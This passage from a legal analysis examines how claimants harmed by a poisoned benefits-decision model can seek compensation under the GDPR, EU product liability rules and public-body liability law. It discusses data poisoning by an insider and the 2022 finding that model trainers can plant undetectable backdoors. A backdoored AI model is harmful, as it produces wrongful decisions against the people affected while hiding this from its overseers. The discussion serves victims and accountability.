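The mother can get her benefit by appealing and showing that she qualifies, without having to prove an attack. This is by far her easiest route, provided she appeals in time. Suppose the deadline is one month and the office discovers the forgeries after two years. She may have accepted the refusal because she had no reason to doubt it. The discovery will then help her only if the office or a court reopens old cases.

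Article 82 of the GDPR lets anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the regulation claim compensation from the controller or processor. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, a 2023 case against the Bulgarian tax authority, after attackers had published data on millions of people. The Court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate. It also held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

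This division of the burden would help people whose files the worker altered. The office would have to produce its access rules, logs and contracts, and gaps in them would count against it. The mother would also have to show that poor security of other people's files caused her own loss. The GDPR covers "any person" who has suffered damage, which supports such a claim, but a court might well reject it.

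Causation is the hardest part to prove. As the earlier example showed, there may be only a one in three chance that the attack caused any given one of the 90 wrongful refusals in her group. If a court requires proof that the attack more likely than not caused the refusal, all 90 people would lose their claims without better evidence, even though 30 of them certainly lost their benefit because of the attack. Rerunning each application through a model trained on clean records could identify the 30, but only the office can easily do that.

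An expert who examined the model might not find the cause. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection will detect. Records of who supplied and changed the training data may therefore be better evidence than the model. This makes the documentation duties in the AI Act and the standards more useful to claimants than their technical wording suggests, provided that a court orders the office to disclose the documents.

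### When nobody can find the attacker

A claimant cannot get compensation from an unknown attacker, so she has to claim against an organisation that failed to prevent the attack. In the Bulgarian case, the Court of Justice held that a controller does not escape liability merely because outsiders caused the damage. It has to prove that it was in no way responsible for the event. If the office and the digitising firm are both responsible for the same damage, each is liable to the victim for all of it, and they can settle their shares afterwards. Lewis Silkin advises organisations that use outside data to ask suppliers for assurances and indemnities. An indemnity protects the office's budget and may help a claimant by giving the office less reason to fight her claim.

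The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes a similar approach to physical injury. It covers products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A woman whose lung cancer goes undetected because hospital software was poisoned can claim against the manufacturer if the software was defective, and weak cybersecurity can make it defective. The fact that a hacker exploited the defect does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

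The mother could not use that directive, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not a refused benefit or discrimination. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault and causation easier to prove in other claims about AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. She would have to rely on the GDPR, discrimination law and her country's rules on the liability of public bodies. Under most of these, her case would depend on what the office knew about its own files.
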